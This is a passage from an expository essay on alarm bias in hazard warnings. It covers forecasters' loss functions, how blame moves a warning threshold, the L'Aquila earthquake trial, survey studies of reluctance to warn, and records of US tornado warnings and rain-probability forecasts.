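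Granger found that the best margin is constant, but he assumed constant uncertainty. Christoffersen and Diebold let the uncertainty vary and found that the best margin varies with it. If the standard deviation doubles to one metre, the forecast should rise to 5.28 metres, and if it halves to a quarter of a metre, the forecast should fall to 4.32. If losses on the dangerous side grow exponentially, doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin. A forecaster who always adds the same margin will add too much in calm periods, and when uncertainty is low enough, she would do better to add none.

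The figure of 4.64 metres is accurate if readers take it as the level the river has a 10% chance of exceeding, but exaggerated if they take it as the level the forecaster expects. Forecasters asked only for "a forecast" may give a mean, a median or some other quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that whoever asks should either say which of these they want or disclose in advance how they will score the answer.

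### Working back from errors to costs

If forecasts shift predictably when one kind of error is worse than the other, an observer might hope to work out from the errors how much worse it is. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tried this on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. Of the 108 participants who had forecast output growth in at least 20 quarters, 90 had underestimated growth on average, and 29 failed a standard test for bias. The standard test assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, though economists had often read failing it as a sign of irrationality.

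Elliott and colleagues dropped that assumption, using a method from *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). They supposed that each forecaster minimizes her average squared error, weighting underestimates by α and overestimates by 1 − α. If she has done this well, α times the total size of her underestimates equals (1 − α) times the total size of her overestimates, so α is the share of her total error that comes from overestimates. If her overestimates add up to 40 percentage points and her underestimates to 60, α is 0.4, and she is behaving as if an overestimate were one and a half times as bad as an underestimate of the same size. Most of the estimates of α fell between 0.3 and 0.5, so fairly mild differences in how forecasters weigh the two errors could account for the bias.

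This calculation gives a cost ratio for any forecaster, even an incompetent one. To turn it into a test, Elliott and colleagues required the same α to explain a forecaster's errors whatever she knew at the time, such as her last error or the latest growth figure. If her errors implied an α of 0.4 after good quarters and 0.7 after bad ones, no single cost ratio would explain them. For two of the sets of information they tried, 7 and 5 of the 108 forecasters, respectively, failed the test at the 5% level, about as many as would fail by chance.

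Passing the test is weak evidence of accurate beliefs, though. Elliott and colleagues warn that with so few forecasts per person, it would often miss a real misuse of information. Even with unlimited data, it can't catch a forecaster who is always too gloomy by the same amount, because her errors don't depend on anything she knew and a single α will fit them. A forecaster's mistaken beliefs can also offset her stronger aversion to one kind of error, so that her forecasts look unbiased and the standard test finds nothing wrong.

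Telling a cautious forecaster from a mistaken one requires more assumptions, as the river example shows. One forecaster expects 4 metres but reports 4.64 because he considers a forecast that is too low worse than one that is too high. Another considers both errors equally bad but wrongly expects 4.64 metres, so he reports the same number. If the uncertainty never changes, their records will be identical. If it does change, the first forecaster's margin should grow and shrink with it, but this distinguishes the two only if the second forecaster's mistake doesn't also grow when the river is hard to predict. Patton and Timmermann describe a general trade-off in which an observer who assumes less about the forecaster's losses has to assume more about how the outcomes arise.

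Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that one can't infer a forecaster's loss function from forecasts and outcomes alone, because many different loss functions lead to the same forecast. They instead estimate which part of the range of outcomes the forecaster is reporting. They tried this on six years of daily rain forecasts for London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using a scale on which 0.5 is the mean and higher levels lean towards more rain. By their estimates, a forecast of 1 millimetre is at about 0.4 and a forecast of 10 millimetres is at about 0.7, so the forecasts overstate the rain when they predict a lot of it.

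Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the "forecaster's dilemma" may explain the overprediction. The public pays most attention to forecasts after something extreme has happened, which rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often. The forecasts come from a computer model, but the people who tune it could introduce this bias. The cause could also be statistical, because any noisy forecast that hasn't been adjusted towards the average will tend to be too high when it is very high. Schmidt and colleagues leave the cause open.

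The best solution is to get information from a source other than the errors. Elliott and colleagues call for data on the losses that forecast errors actually cause. They also looked at a smaller survey that records where forecasters work. They expected academics to have less reason to produce biased forecasts than economists in industry, whose firms may lose more from an error in one direction than in the other. They found the size and direction of any bias harder to predict for forecasters in banking. As expected, the academics' α was closer to one half. None of the academics failed the joint test of rationality and equal losses, while six of the 15 banking forecasters did. The sample included only six academics, so these results are only suggestive.

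### What spoils the count

All of these tests assume that someone has correctly recorded which warnings came true, and close calls can make this difficult. Under the standard count, a tornado that touches down just outside the warned area counts as both a false alarm and a missed event. In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes and colleagues object that this gives forecasters no credit for being nearly right. They argue that a warning that is off by two minutes deserves a different grade from one that is off by two hours.

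They propose five grades, based on how far the warning was wrong about the event's intensity, location and timing: unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned and falsely warned. A weak tornado would be over-warned on intensity if the forecaster had warned of a violent one. Each grade compares a single warning with what followed, so even an unbiased forecaster will get some "over-warned" grades. These would suggest alarm bias only if they regularly outweighed the "under-warned" grades by more than the consequences of each kind of error justify.

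The grading can change a record a good deal. The forecaster in the imaginary district had 24 false alarms in 32 warnings. If six of those false alarms were close calls, only 18 warnings were plainly false, and her false alarm ratio falls from 75% to 56%. But a generous definition of "close" will turn almost any false alarm into a partial success, especially for a service that warns large areas for long periods. The auditor should fix the definition before looking at the outcomes, and check how many close calls the same warnings would have scored if issued at random.

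Unobserved events also inflate the count of false alarms. A tornado that crosses empty farmland at night may have no witnesses, and the warning for it will be recorded as a false alarm. If this happened with four of the forecaster's warnings, her actual false alarm ratio would be 20 in 32, or about 63%. She would also have missed some unseen tornadoes on days without a warning, so correcting the record might not improve her hit rate. And if surveyors search for damage mainly where there was a warning, they will find more of the tornadoes she predicted than of those she missed.

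Averted events are the hardest to deal with. A siren has no effect on a tornado, but an attacker may call off an attack when the target's defenders go on alert, and a health service may stop an outbreak. Suppose a warner reports 100 threats, correctly giving each a 20% chance of being carried out if nobody responds. Twenty would have gone ahead, but the response stops half of them. Her record now has 90 false alarms instead of 80, and the threats she rated at 20% came to pass 10% of the time. On a calibration curve, she looks the same as someone who doubles the true probabilities.

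When a warning can prevent the harm but not the hazard, an auditor can reduce the problem by counting hazards instead of harm, so that a tornado still counts if everyone had reached shelter. For threats that warnings can affect, the auditor can look for cases where nobody acted on the warning, or for traces of the event, such as an attacker's plans. Without such evidence, "the warning worked" could excuse any false alarm. A warner who makes this claim should be able to show that the event was coming and that the response could have stopped it.

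### Judging a claim of alarm bias

An auditor who wants to know whether a service has an alarm bias can take these steps in order:

1. Define the event, the area and the period, and decide how to treat close calls, unobserved events and averted events, before looking at the outcomes.
2. Collect all the forecasts, including those for days when the service gave no warning. A collection of famous failures will mislead in one direction or the other.
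3. If the service stated probabilities, draw the calibration curve. Points well below the diagonal mean that it overstated the danger, whether or not it believed its own figures.
4. Find the least certain warnings and how often they came true, and convert that share into a cost ratio.
5. Compare this ratio with what false alarms and missed events cost the people being warned, leaving out any blame that falls on the warner. If the probabilities were accurate and the service still warned at a lower probability than those costs justify, the bias is in the threshold.
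6. Compare the public message with the service's own estimate at the time. Accurate probabilities and a sensible threshold don't rule out an exaggerated message.
7. Check that the errors lean towards alarm by more than chance would explain. If there are too few cases to tell, the charge of bias is unproven, and so is the defence that the service was only being careful.

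## How blame moves the warner's threshold

A warner has a personal stake in the decision to warn. If a storm strikes and the forecaster hasn't warned of it, residents lose their houses and she may lose her job. If she warns and no storm comes, residents lose a day's work and she gets some angry phone calls. The cost-loss rule excludes the consequences for the forecaster because only she bears them, but she may find it hard to disregard them when deciding whether to warn.

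### The private threshold

Call the blame for a missed event m and the blame for a false alarm f, and suppose for now that the forecaster cares about nothing else. If the chance of an event is p, she can expect blame of p × m for staying silent and (1 − p) × f for warning. Warning is the safer choice for her when p × m > (1 − p) × f, which rearranges to

p > f/(f + m)

The public's threshold has the same form. In the worked example, a missed event was 19 times as bad for the public as a false alarm, and the best threshold was 5%. If a missed event also brings the forecaster 19 times as much blame as a false alarm, her private threshold is 1/(1 + 19), which is also 5%. When blame is proportional to the public's losses, even a selfish forecaster has a reason to warn at the threshold that is best for the public.

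Suppose instead that newspapers relentlessly criticize anyone who misses a disaster, while hardly anybody complains about false alarms, so that m is 99 times f. Her threshold then falls to 1%, about 95% of her warnings are false, and the total loss to the public is about 1,972, barely less than with no warnings.

Now suppose people complain so loudly about false alarms that m is only four times f. Her threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. She needs a likelihood ratio above 99/4, or about 25, so she waits for a reading above 2.60. She catches only 27 events, about 63% of her warnings are false, and the total cost is about 1,527.

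| Blame for a miss, as a multiple of blame for a false alarm | Private threshold | Hits | Missed events | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false | Total cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 95% | 1,972 |
| **19** | **5%** | **57** | **43** | **337** | **86%** | **1,255** |
| 4 | 20% | 27 | 73 | 46 | 63% | 1,527 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 90 | 5 | 33% | 1,820 |

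Blame can therefore cause either error, though few warners care only about blame. If the forecaster adds her own blame to the public's losses, in the same units, her threshold becomes (C + f)/(L + f + m). This lies between the public threshold and the private one, so she errs in the same direction as a forecaster who cares only about blame, but by less. With f at 4 and m at 16, for example, she would warn at 12.5%, halfway between 5% and 20%, and the total cost would be about 1,391.

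Lost trust harms the public, though it is easily confused with blame, which falls on the warner. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) simulates a community whose trust in flood warnings changes with each false alarm and each missed flood. When false alarms damage trust far more than missed floods do, the threshold that minimizes losses is higher, and the adjustment matters more as forecasts become more accurate. A forecaster who raises her threshold after complaints may therefore be protecting the warning system as well as herself. The simulation assumes the size of these effects, so it can't show how much trust real communities lose.

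### Keeping critics quiet

A mistake brings blame only if somebody notices it and complains. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who want to do a good job but also want outsiders to think they are competent. Her officials regulate electricity companies, but like warners, they face a choice between two possible errors.

In the model, a company's costs are either low or high, with equal probability. The regulator should be tough on prices if costs are low and generous if they are high, but she has only an imperfect signal of which they are. The company knows its costs, and it announces that it will publicize her mistakes if she is tough and keep quiet if she is generous.

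Suppose able regulators read the signal correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and an observer initially thinks a regulator is equally likely to be either. If a tough decision turns out to be right, the observer puts the chance that she is able at 60%. If it turns out to be wrong, he puts it at 20%. When he can check her decisions, his estimate will average 56% if she is able and 44% if she is less able. A generous decision, which he can't check, leaves the estimate at 50%. The less able regulator therefore has a reason to be generous even when her signal favors a tough decision.

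A less able regulator won't always give in to the temptation to be generous. If less able regulators were never tough, observers would treat toughness as proof of ability, and she would want to be tough too. In equilibrium, less able regulators who care enough about their reputation sometimes follow the signal and sometimes are generous regardless of it, so there are too many generous decisions overall.

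The bias depends on which mistakes become public. If the company exposed only generous mistakes, the less able regulators would be too tough. If it exposed every mistake, or none, the bias would disappear. By the same logic, we should expect warners to lean towards whichever error is easier to hide. A hurricane that strikes without warning exposes the forecaster's mistake, while a false alarm in a secret memo to a minister may never become public.

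Exposing every mistake may not remove the bias when the hazard is rare, because Leaver's result assumes that both states are equally likely. A forecaster who never warns of a rare hazard makes few mistakes that could be exposed, as Finley's critic showed.

Leaver tested the model on US state utility commissions. She reasoned that commissioners with longer terms worry less about what future employers think, and so should be readier to review electricity prices when companies' costs are falling, even though the companies don't want a review. The rival theory, in which companies buy regulators' favour and long terms make this easier, predicts fewer reviews under longer terms. Her estimates fit the first theory. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of a review in a given year, and about 12 points where operating costs were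 lowest. She estimates that adding a year to the term saves each household around $20 per year. This is good evidence that fear of criticism affects officials' decisions, though only indirect evidence about warners.

### Why sound decisions attract blame

Critics judge warners partly by what happens afterwards, so even a forecaster with the right threshold has reason to fear blame. In the worked example, she misses 43 events and gives 337 false alarms. She seems to have been wrong on those 380 days, although she made the best available decision each day.

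Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Hindsight bias means believing, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the forecaster correctly puts the chance of a tornado at 3%, stays silent because her threshold is 5%, and a tornado strikes. A critic with outcome bias accepts the 3% but blames her anyway. A critic with hindsight bias thinks the same radar images showed a 30% chance, which would have justified a warning.

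If she wrote down her 3% estimate and her reasons beforehand, she can answer the second critic. This doesn't answer the first, who already accepts her figure. Her best reply to him is her record of other cases, which shows how often she stayed silent at 3% and nothing happened.

Both biases also apply to false alarms. If she warns at 10% and no tornado comes, one critic will say she wasted people's time and another that the sky never looked dangerous. The biases help explain why sound decisions attract blame, but whether a warner warns too much or too little depends on how harshly critics judge missed events compared with false alarms, relative to the harm each does.

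### The L'Aquila earthquake

In the best-known case of blame for a disaster warning, scientists went on trial over a reassurance, although the case is often misremembered as a conviction for failing to predict an earthquake. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, reconstruct the events from more than 1,100 pages of court documents.

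A long series of small earthquakes began near L'Aquila, in central Italy, in October 2008, and over 100 tremors shook the area in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, added to the anxiety by predicting earthquakes from radon gas emissions, a method that mainstream scientists do not accept. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, but a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

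Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, was furious about the announcement, because nobody can promise that there will be no earthquake. But he also wanted to calm people down, so he called a meeting of the Major Risks Committee, a panel of scientists that advises the department. He told a regional councillor to say publicly that they were meeting "not because we are afraid or worried, but because we want to reassure".

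The meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March lasted an hour. A regional official reported that the police had identified the people spreading alarm. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings.

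The public heard a much more comforting message, from an interview that Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had given to a local television station earlier that day. He said that the tremors were normal and there was no danger, claimed that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and suggested that people drink a glass of the local wine instead of worrying. Broadcasters used this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting. At 3:32 on the morning of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

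In October 2012, a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Judge Marco Billi found that their risk assessment had been superficial and that the resulting information had wrongly reassured many people. He faulted the scientists for ignoring the vulnerability of the city's buildings and for failing to correct what the department told the public.

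Scientists around the world protested, but Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argued that the trial was about public communication. The appeal court moved closer to their view in November 2014. It cleared the six scientists, holding that their analysis was scientifically correct and that only the department was responsible for informing the public. The judges reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they acquitted him of manslaughter in 16 cases but not in the other 13. On 20 November 2015, Italy's highest court rejected every appeal against the scientists' acquittal, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the country's geophysics institute. The court also left De Bernardinis's conviction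 in place.

The one conviction that survived was for telling the public there was no danger, the opposite of an exaggerated warning. The courts never punished anyone for failing to predict the earthquake. The scientists could be right that a large earthquake was unlikely even though one came, but De Bernardinis's claim was wrong given what everyone knew at the time. Outcome bias probably still played a part in the case. The interview would have been just as misleading if no earthquake had followed, but it is hard to imagine anyone going to court over it.

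The officials' fear of causing alarm had some basis in experience. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano (2013) recalls that in January 1985 the civil protection chief Giuseppe Zamberletti moved 100,000 people from their homes in Garfagnana, Tuscany, after the seismologist Enzo Boschi reported that strong shocks were possible. No strong shocks followed. Critics attacked Boschi, and Zamberletti faced accusations of causing needless alarm. In 2009 Zamberletti was president of the Major Risks Committee, though he missed the L'Aquila meeting, and Boschi was one of the six scientists convicted in 2012 and later cleared. By contrast, Etienne and Palermo note that authorities in countries such as Italy had sometimes played down risks with few consequences for themselves.

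The convictions may have reversed these incentives. On 31 January 2013, after more small tremors in Garfagnana, local councils urged residents to consider sleeping away from home, and thousands did. Again, no large earthquake followed. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013), a spokeswoman for the Department of Civil Protection complained that scientists who put a risk somewhere between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero. If she was right, the trial had led them to exaggerate probabilities instead of openly lowering the threshold for a warning.

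This is weak evidence, though. The spokeswoman worked for the department whose former deputy head had just been convicted, and the president of INGV partly blamed how officials had passed on the warning. The BBC also reports that the people of Garfagnana had never panicked like this before, which overlooks the much larger evacuation of 1985. Blitz Quotidiano adds that the recent destructive earthquake in Emilia, a neighbouring region, was still on people's minds.

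### The reluctance to warn

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found, in ten studies with 5,342 participants in all, that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. This is the main evidence against the idea that most warners warn too much because they fear blame for silence more than blame for a false alarm.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who believed there was a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions if it came. Even if "millions" meant only two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, so there was a good case for a warning. Half the participants learned that the warning would carry their names, and the other half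 that it would be anonymous but that decision-makers would still take it seriously. On average, participants were less willing to warn in public than anonymously (4.56 versus 5.25 on a seven-point scale) and more concerned about blame (4.12 versus 2.90).

In a second study, Caviola and colleagues asked some of 539 American participants to imagine a 1% chance of a storm that would kill 100 million people, and others a 99% chance of one that would kill a million, so the expected deaths were almost the same. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of publicly. The average was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. They also expected more blame for warning of the unlikely storm (4.39 against 3.65). The 381 Chinese participants who answered the same questions were more willing than the Americans to pay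 for anonymity in both cases.

The pattern also appeared among people who might have to give such warnings. In one study, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue and would warn of it in a newspaper article. Those who faced a 1% chance of losing $100 million were less inclined to sign the article than those who faced a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The averages were 3.87 and 4.14 on a five-point scale, where higher scores apparently meant a stronger preference for signing. If so, both groups leaned towards using their own names on average.

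Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to imagine warning the government and the public about two risks from advanced AI. One risk was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but moderate, and both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risk (3.56) than for warning of the likely one (2.96).

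These fears seem justified. In another study, a sample that included judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn as less justifiable when the harm did not occur. Outcome bias affected even people trained to judge conduct by what someone knew at the time.

Most of these studies use imagined scenarios, and people may act differently when their jobs or other people's lives are at stake. In the virus study, the gap between public and anonymous warnings was only about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and even the public average was slightly above the midpoint. A more basic limitation is that the comparisons measure fear of blame for warning (f) but reveal little about fear of blame for silence (m). For instance, only the policymakers knew of the threat, so nobody could have caught them keeping quiet. The results are good evidence that f matters, but they don't show that it outweighs m for someone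 whose job is to warn.

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* also provides some evidence from real warners, field epidemiologists who were asked what stops people from reporting disease outbreaks. Of the respondents, 24 (42.9%) considered fear of punishment or blame for reporting a high-impact barrier, and 22 (39.3%) said the same of pressure not to report. These figures reflect opinions from a small sample and don't measure how many outbreaks went unreported.

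Some of the officials in this study feared blame for failing to prevent the outbreak. The simple formula leaves this out by assuming that a correct warning brings no blame. If a correct warning brings blame g, the threshold becomes f/(f + m − g). With f at 1, m at 19 and g at 15, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. If g equals m, an official gains nothing by reporting even an outbreak she is certain of.

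### Hiding names and stating odds

Caviola and colleagues' main proposed remedy is to let experts warn anonymously. An institution would publish the warner's arguments, evidence, risk estimate and relevant expertise, but not her name. Anonymity reduces f to almost nothing, so someone who cares about the public can warn whenever she thinks it worthwhile. It also removes the penalty for careless or malicious warnings. Readers could not check an anonymous expert's past accuracy unless the institution kept each person's warnings together under a code name.

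Stating the probability has fewer drawbacks. When a risk did not materialize, participants in one of the studies trusted the warner more and blamed her less if she had given its likelihood. A stated figure also lets an auditor check her calibration.

Caviola and colleagues also suggest having institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones. An expert answering a routine question is less likely to look alarmist. The request also gives her a duty to speak, which makes it riskier for her to leave out something that later happens.

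### Which way blame pushes

Whether a warner will warn too much or too little depends on how m/f compares with the public's own ratio of losses. Suppose again that the public's ratio is 19 and that blame starts out in proportion, with f at 1 and m at 19. The warner's threshold is then 5%, but four conditions can move it.

An assigned duty to warn raises m, because people know whom to blame for silence. Without such a duty, a miss is often no particular person's fault. If critics trace only one missed event in five to a given expert, her average blame for a miss falls from 19 to 3.8 and her threshold rises to 21%. The Italian appeal court relied on a similar distinction when it held the department responsible for informing the public and the scientists responsible only for advising the department.

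The threshold also depends on how visible each kind of error is, as in Leaver's model. If everybody hears about missed events but only one false alarm in five becomes public, f falls to 0.2 and the threshold to about 1%. A health official who can contain an outbreak quietly is in the opposite position, because the public may never learn that she failed to warn them.

The third condition is who bears the burden of protection. A false alarm that closes a port for a day costs a few shipping companies a lot, and they know where to complain. If their complaints raise f to 5, the threshold rises to 21%. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, observes that people who stand to lose from a safety team's advice have a reason to discredit the team. When the burden is small or spread over many people, few complain. Residents who evacuated in Garfagnana in 2013 told the BBC that they hadn't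 really minded. Their children played with friends until the small hours, and the council brought chairs.

These three conditions often occur together. A national weather service has a duty to warn, its missed storms are obvious, and most of its false alarms take up little of each resident's time, so blame should push it towards over-warning. A scientist who alone suspects a speculative danger has no duty to speak and can stay silent without anyone noticing. If the precaution she would recommend is expensive, blame should push her towards silence. For intelligence agencies, the direction may change over time as critics shift their attention between missed attacks and false alarms.

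The fourth condition, whether others have already warned, can change the incentives quickly. Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if they would not be the first, since any blame would then fall on several people. If m is 4 for every expert, and those who warn equally share the blame of 1 for a false alarm, the first expert to warn needs a probability of at least 20%. The second bears only half the blame and needs 11%, and the third needs about 8%. If every expert thinks the probability is 12%, nobody will warn first, but if someone bolder does, the rest will follow.

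Caviola and colleagues produced a cascade of this kind in a simulation. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about the dangers of AI, as a real example of someone whose warning made it easier for others to speak. A cascade can correct a silence that has lasted too long, but it can also lead to too much warning, because each new warner needs less evidence than the one before. Ten experts who sign a warning one after another may therefore provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same conclusion separately.

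## Weather warnings: what the record shows

Weather forecasters' fear of blame would be expected to make them over-warn, and American records make it possible to check whether they do. The National Weather Service has data on its tornado warnings since 1986, and researchers have compared millions of rain forecasts with the weather that followed.

### How forecasters issue and score a tornado warning

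The National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch for a group of counties when conditions favour tornadoes. A warning is more urgent and comes from one of 122 local offices, where a forecaster decides, usually from radar, whether a particular storm is dangerous enough to warrant one. The forecaster also chooses how long the warning lasts and what area it covers. Since October 2007, forecasters have drawn a polygon around the storm's likely path instead of warning whole counties.

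After a tornado warning expires, the service checks whether a tornado occurred inside the warned area while the warning was in force. Besides the 71% limit on its false alarm ratio, the service currently aims for a hit rate of at least 72% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes, according to Bewley and colleagues.

Official scores can make late warnings look better than they were. On 13 December 2022, a tornado in the Dallas and Fort Worth region stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, so people at the start of its path had no warning. But the National Weather Service averages lead time over every minute of a tornado's track, which gave this one an official lead time of 2.65 minutes. By the same method, it counts as about 59% of a hit. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had been publishing these averages under an older definition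 of lead time, the time between the warning and the tornado, which made its lead times look about 12% longer than they were.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia count a hit only if the warning came before the tornado touched down. Otherwise, they point out, a service that never warned in advance but spotted every tornado once it had formed would score 100%. Their definition also lets them compare the years of county warnings directly with the years of polygon warnings.

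### Better warnings, but no earlier

The share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from about a quarter in 1986 to about 70% in the early 2000s. It stayed near that level until 2011, then dropped to around half.

| Year | Warned before touchdown | Warned only after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
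| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The official average lead time also rose in the early years because forecasters gave advance warning of a larger share of tornadoes, not because the warnings came earlier. Under the rules before 2007, a tornado without an advance warning had a lead time of zero, so the official average was the share of tornadoes warned in advance multiplied by the average lead time for those tornadoes. A forecaster who gives 20 minutes' notice of half her tornadoes has an average of 10 minutes. If she starts warning of three quarters of them with the same notice, her average rises to 15.

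Something similar happened nationally. From 1986 to 2011, tornadoes with an advance warning had an average lead time of 18.8 minutes, with no significant trend. Multiplying that average by the shares in the table gives about 5 minutes for 1986 and 13 for 2011. Forecasters warned of a far larger share of tornadoes in 2011, but the people they warned had no more time, on average, to take shelter.

The false alarm ratio fell only slowly over the same period, and was still about 75% between 2008 and 2011. Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to explain how forecasters caught so many more tornadoes without a higher share of false alarms. They measured skill as the distance between two bell curves, one for storms that produce tornadoes and one for storms that don't. Skill improved in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new network of radars, and again in the early 2000s. In the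 late 1990s it stayed about the same, but forecasters lowered their threshold for issuing a warning, so they caught many more tornadoes with only a small change in the false alarm ratio.

The switch to polygons in 2007 made little or no difference to either the hit rate or the lead time. It may have made false alarms less of a burden, because a polygon can leave out the parts of a county that the storm will miss. That benefit would not appear in the false alarm ratio, which counts each false alarm once, however many people take shelter.

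### What happened after 2011

In the spring of 2011, tornadoes devastated several parts of the United States, including Joplin, Missouri. Official reviews afterwards called for fewer false alarms. From 2012, the false alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with advance warning, which averaged about 66% from 2008 to 2011 and 53% from 2012 to 2016. The average lead time for tornadoes with advance warning fell to 15.6 minutes.

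Brooks and Correia found that forecasters had moved back along the same skill curve, issuing fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes, as they would if they had simply raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Better forecasting would have reduced false alarms without missing more tornadoes. The calculation assumes that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider will produce a tornado. Brooks and Correia admit that this figure is arbitrary, but say changing it would not alter the overall pattern.

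Other explanations fit less well. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes hardly changed, and that change accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in the hit rate. The later years had fewer large outbreaks, when tornadoes are easier to forecast, but that should have increased false alarms as well as misses. Forecasters hadn't faced the same pressure over false alarms in severe thunderstorm warnings, and those warnings showed little or no change in 2012.

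Forecasters also began to issue shorter warnings. The usual length fell from 45 minutes to 30, and the average fell as much in one year as it would have in more than 20 under the previous trend. Shorter warnings probably account for some of the lost hits, since a 30-minute warning doesn't cover a tornado that touches down 40 minutes after the warning is issued.

There is strong evidence that the threshold rose, but only circumstantial evidence of why. Brooks and Correia infer the new emphasis on false alarms from the warnings and the timing of the change. Bewley and colleagues interviewed people who acknowledged the decline, but could not establish its cause. If the inference is right, a season of disasters made forecasters warn less, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly feared blame for missed events.

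Whether the change was a mistake depends on how much worse it is to miss a tornado than to raise a false alarm. Brooks and Correia estimate that each percentage point cut from the false alarm ratio lowered the hit rate by about two points. Suppose there are 1,000 tornadoes, with one warning for each hit, and the false alarm ratio falls from 75% to 70% while the hit rate falls from 65% to 55%. Hits then fall from 650 to 550, and false alarms from 1,950 to about 1,283. Forecasters avoid between six and seven false alarms for each extra miss, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed tornado is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

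Seven seems far too low for a tornado that flattens a town, but most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, which usually do light to moderate damage. Between 2008 and 2022, the service reported an average of about 1,400 tornadoes a year, of which only 44 were in the three most severe categories. Its average lead time for tornadoes in those categories has met the official goal since 2008. Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated the costs of the two errors, so nobody can say with confidence whether the old or the new threshold was closer to the best.

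From fiscal year 2011 to 2022, the service met its official false alarm target in 9 of 12 years but fell short on hit rate and lead time. Bewley and colleagues also could not explain the large differences they found between local offices with similar numbers of tornadoes. They published their evaluation in July 2025, but its data end in 2022, so it can't show whether forecasters have lowered their threshold again since then.

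Tornado warnings of this kind give no probability that an auditor could check for exaggeration, so any over-warning in this record comes from the threshold for issuing them.

### Rain forecasts and the "wet bias"

Rain forecasts are easier to audit because forecasters state a probability every day and soon find out whether it rained. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The Weather Channel, a commercial company, is a leading source of forecasts for the American public.

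The company's short-range forecasts were well calibrated when they put the chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but not when they put it below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the company overstated the chance of rain, and did so significantly from April to September. People often call this a "wet bias".

The statistician Nate Silver popularized an explanation based on customers' complaints. Someone who gets soaked after leaving her umbrella at home because of a forecast will be angry with the forecaster, while someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day will probably forget about it. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to overstate small chances of rain. If this is right, blame distorts the stated probability rather than the threshold for a warning.

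The explanation is plausible, and the seasonal pattern may support it, since unexpected rain spoils more plans in summer. But summer showers are also scattered and hard to predict, so poor forecasting could produce the same pattern.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim attributed the earlier results, from about 169,000 forecasts, to The Weather Channel's forecasting policies and tools in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a conference version of their later study. For example, the company deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. This rule distorts the probabilities whether or not anyone is worried about complaints.

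For *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim collected almost 13 million forecasts made between November 2008 and October 2010 by The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and the private company CustomWeather. By then the wet bias at low probabilities was small. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained between 14% and 18% of the time across four regions. An error of that size would rarely change anyone's decision to carry an umbrella.

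Other figures from those regions don't fit the complaint theory well. When the company said there was no chance of rain, it rained between 4% and 10% of the time. When it said 10%, it rained 11% or 12% of the time. A forecaster afraid of complaints from customers caught without umbrellas should have been most careful with these forecasts. But the figures include forecasts up to nine days ahead, and the company may have changed its methods since the first study, so they don't rule out an earlier policy of exaggeration.

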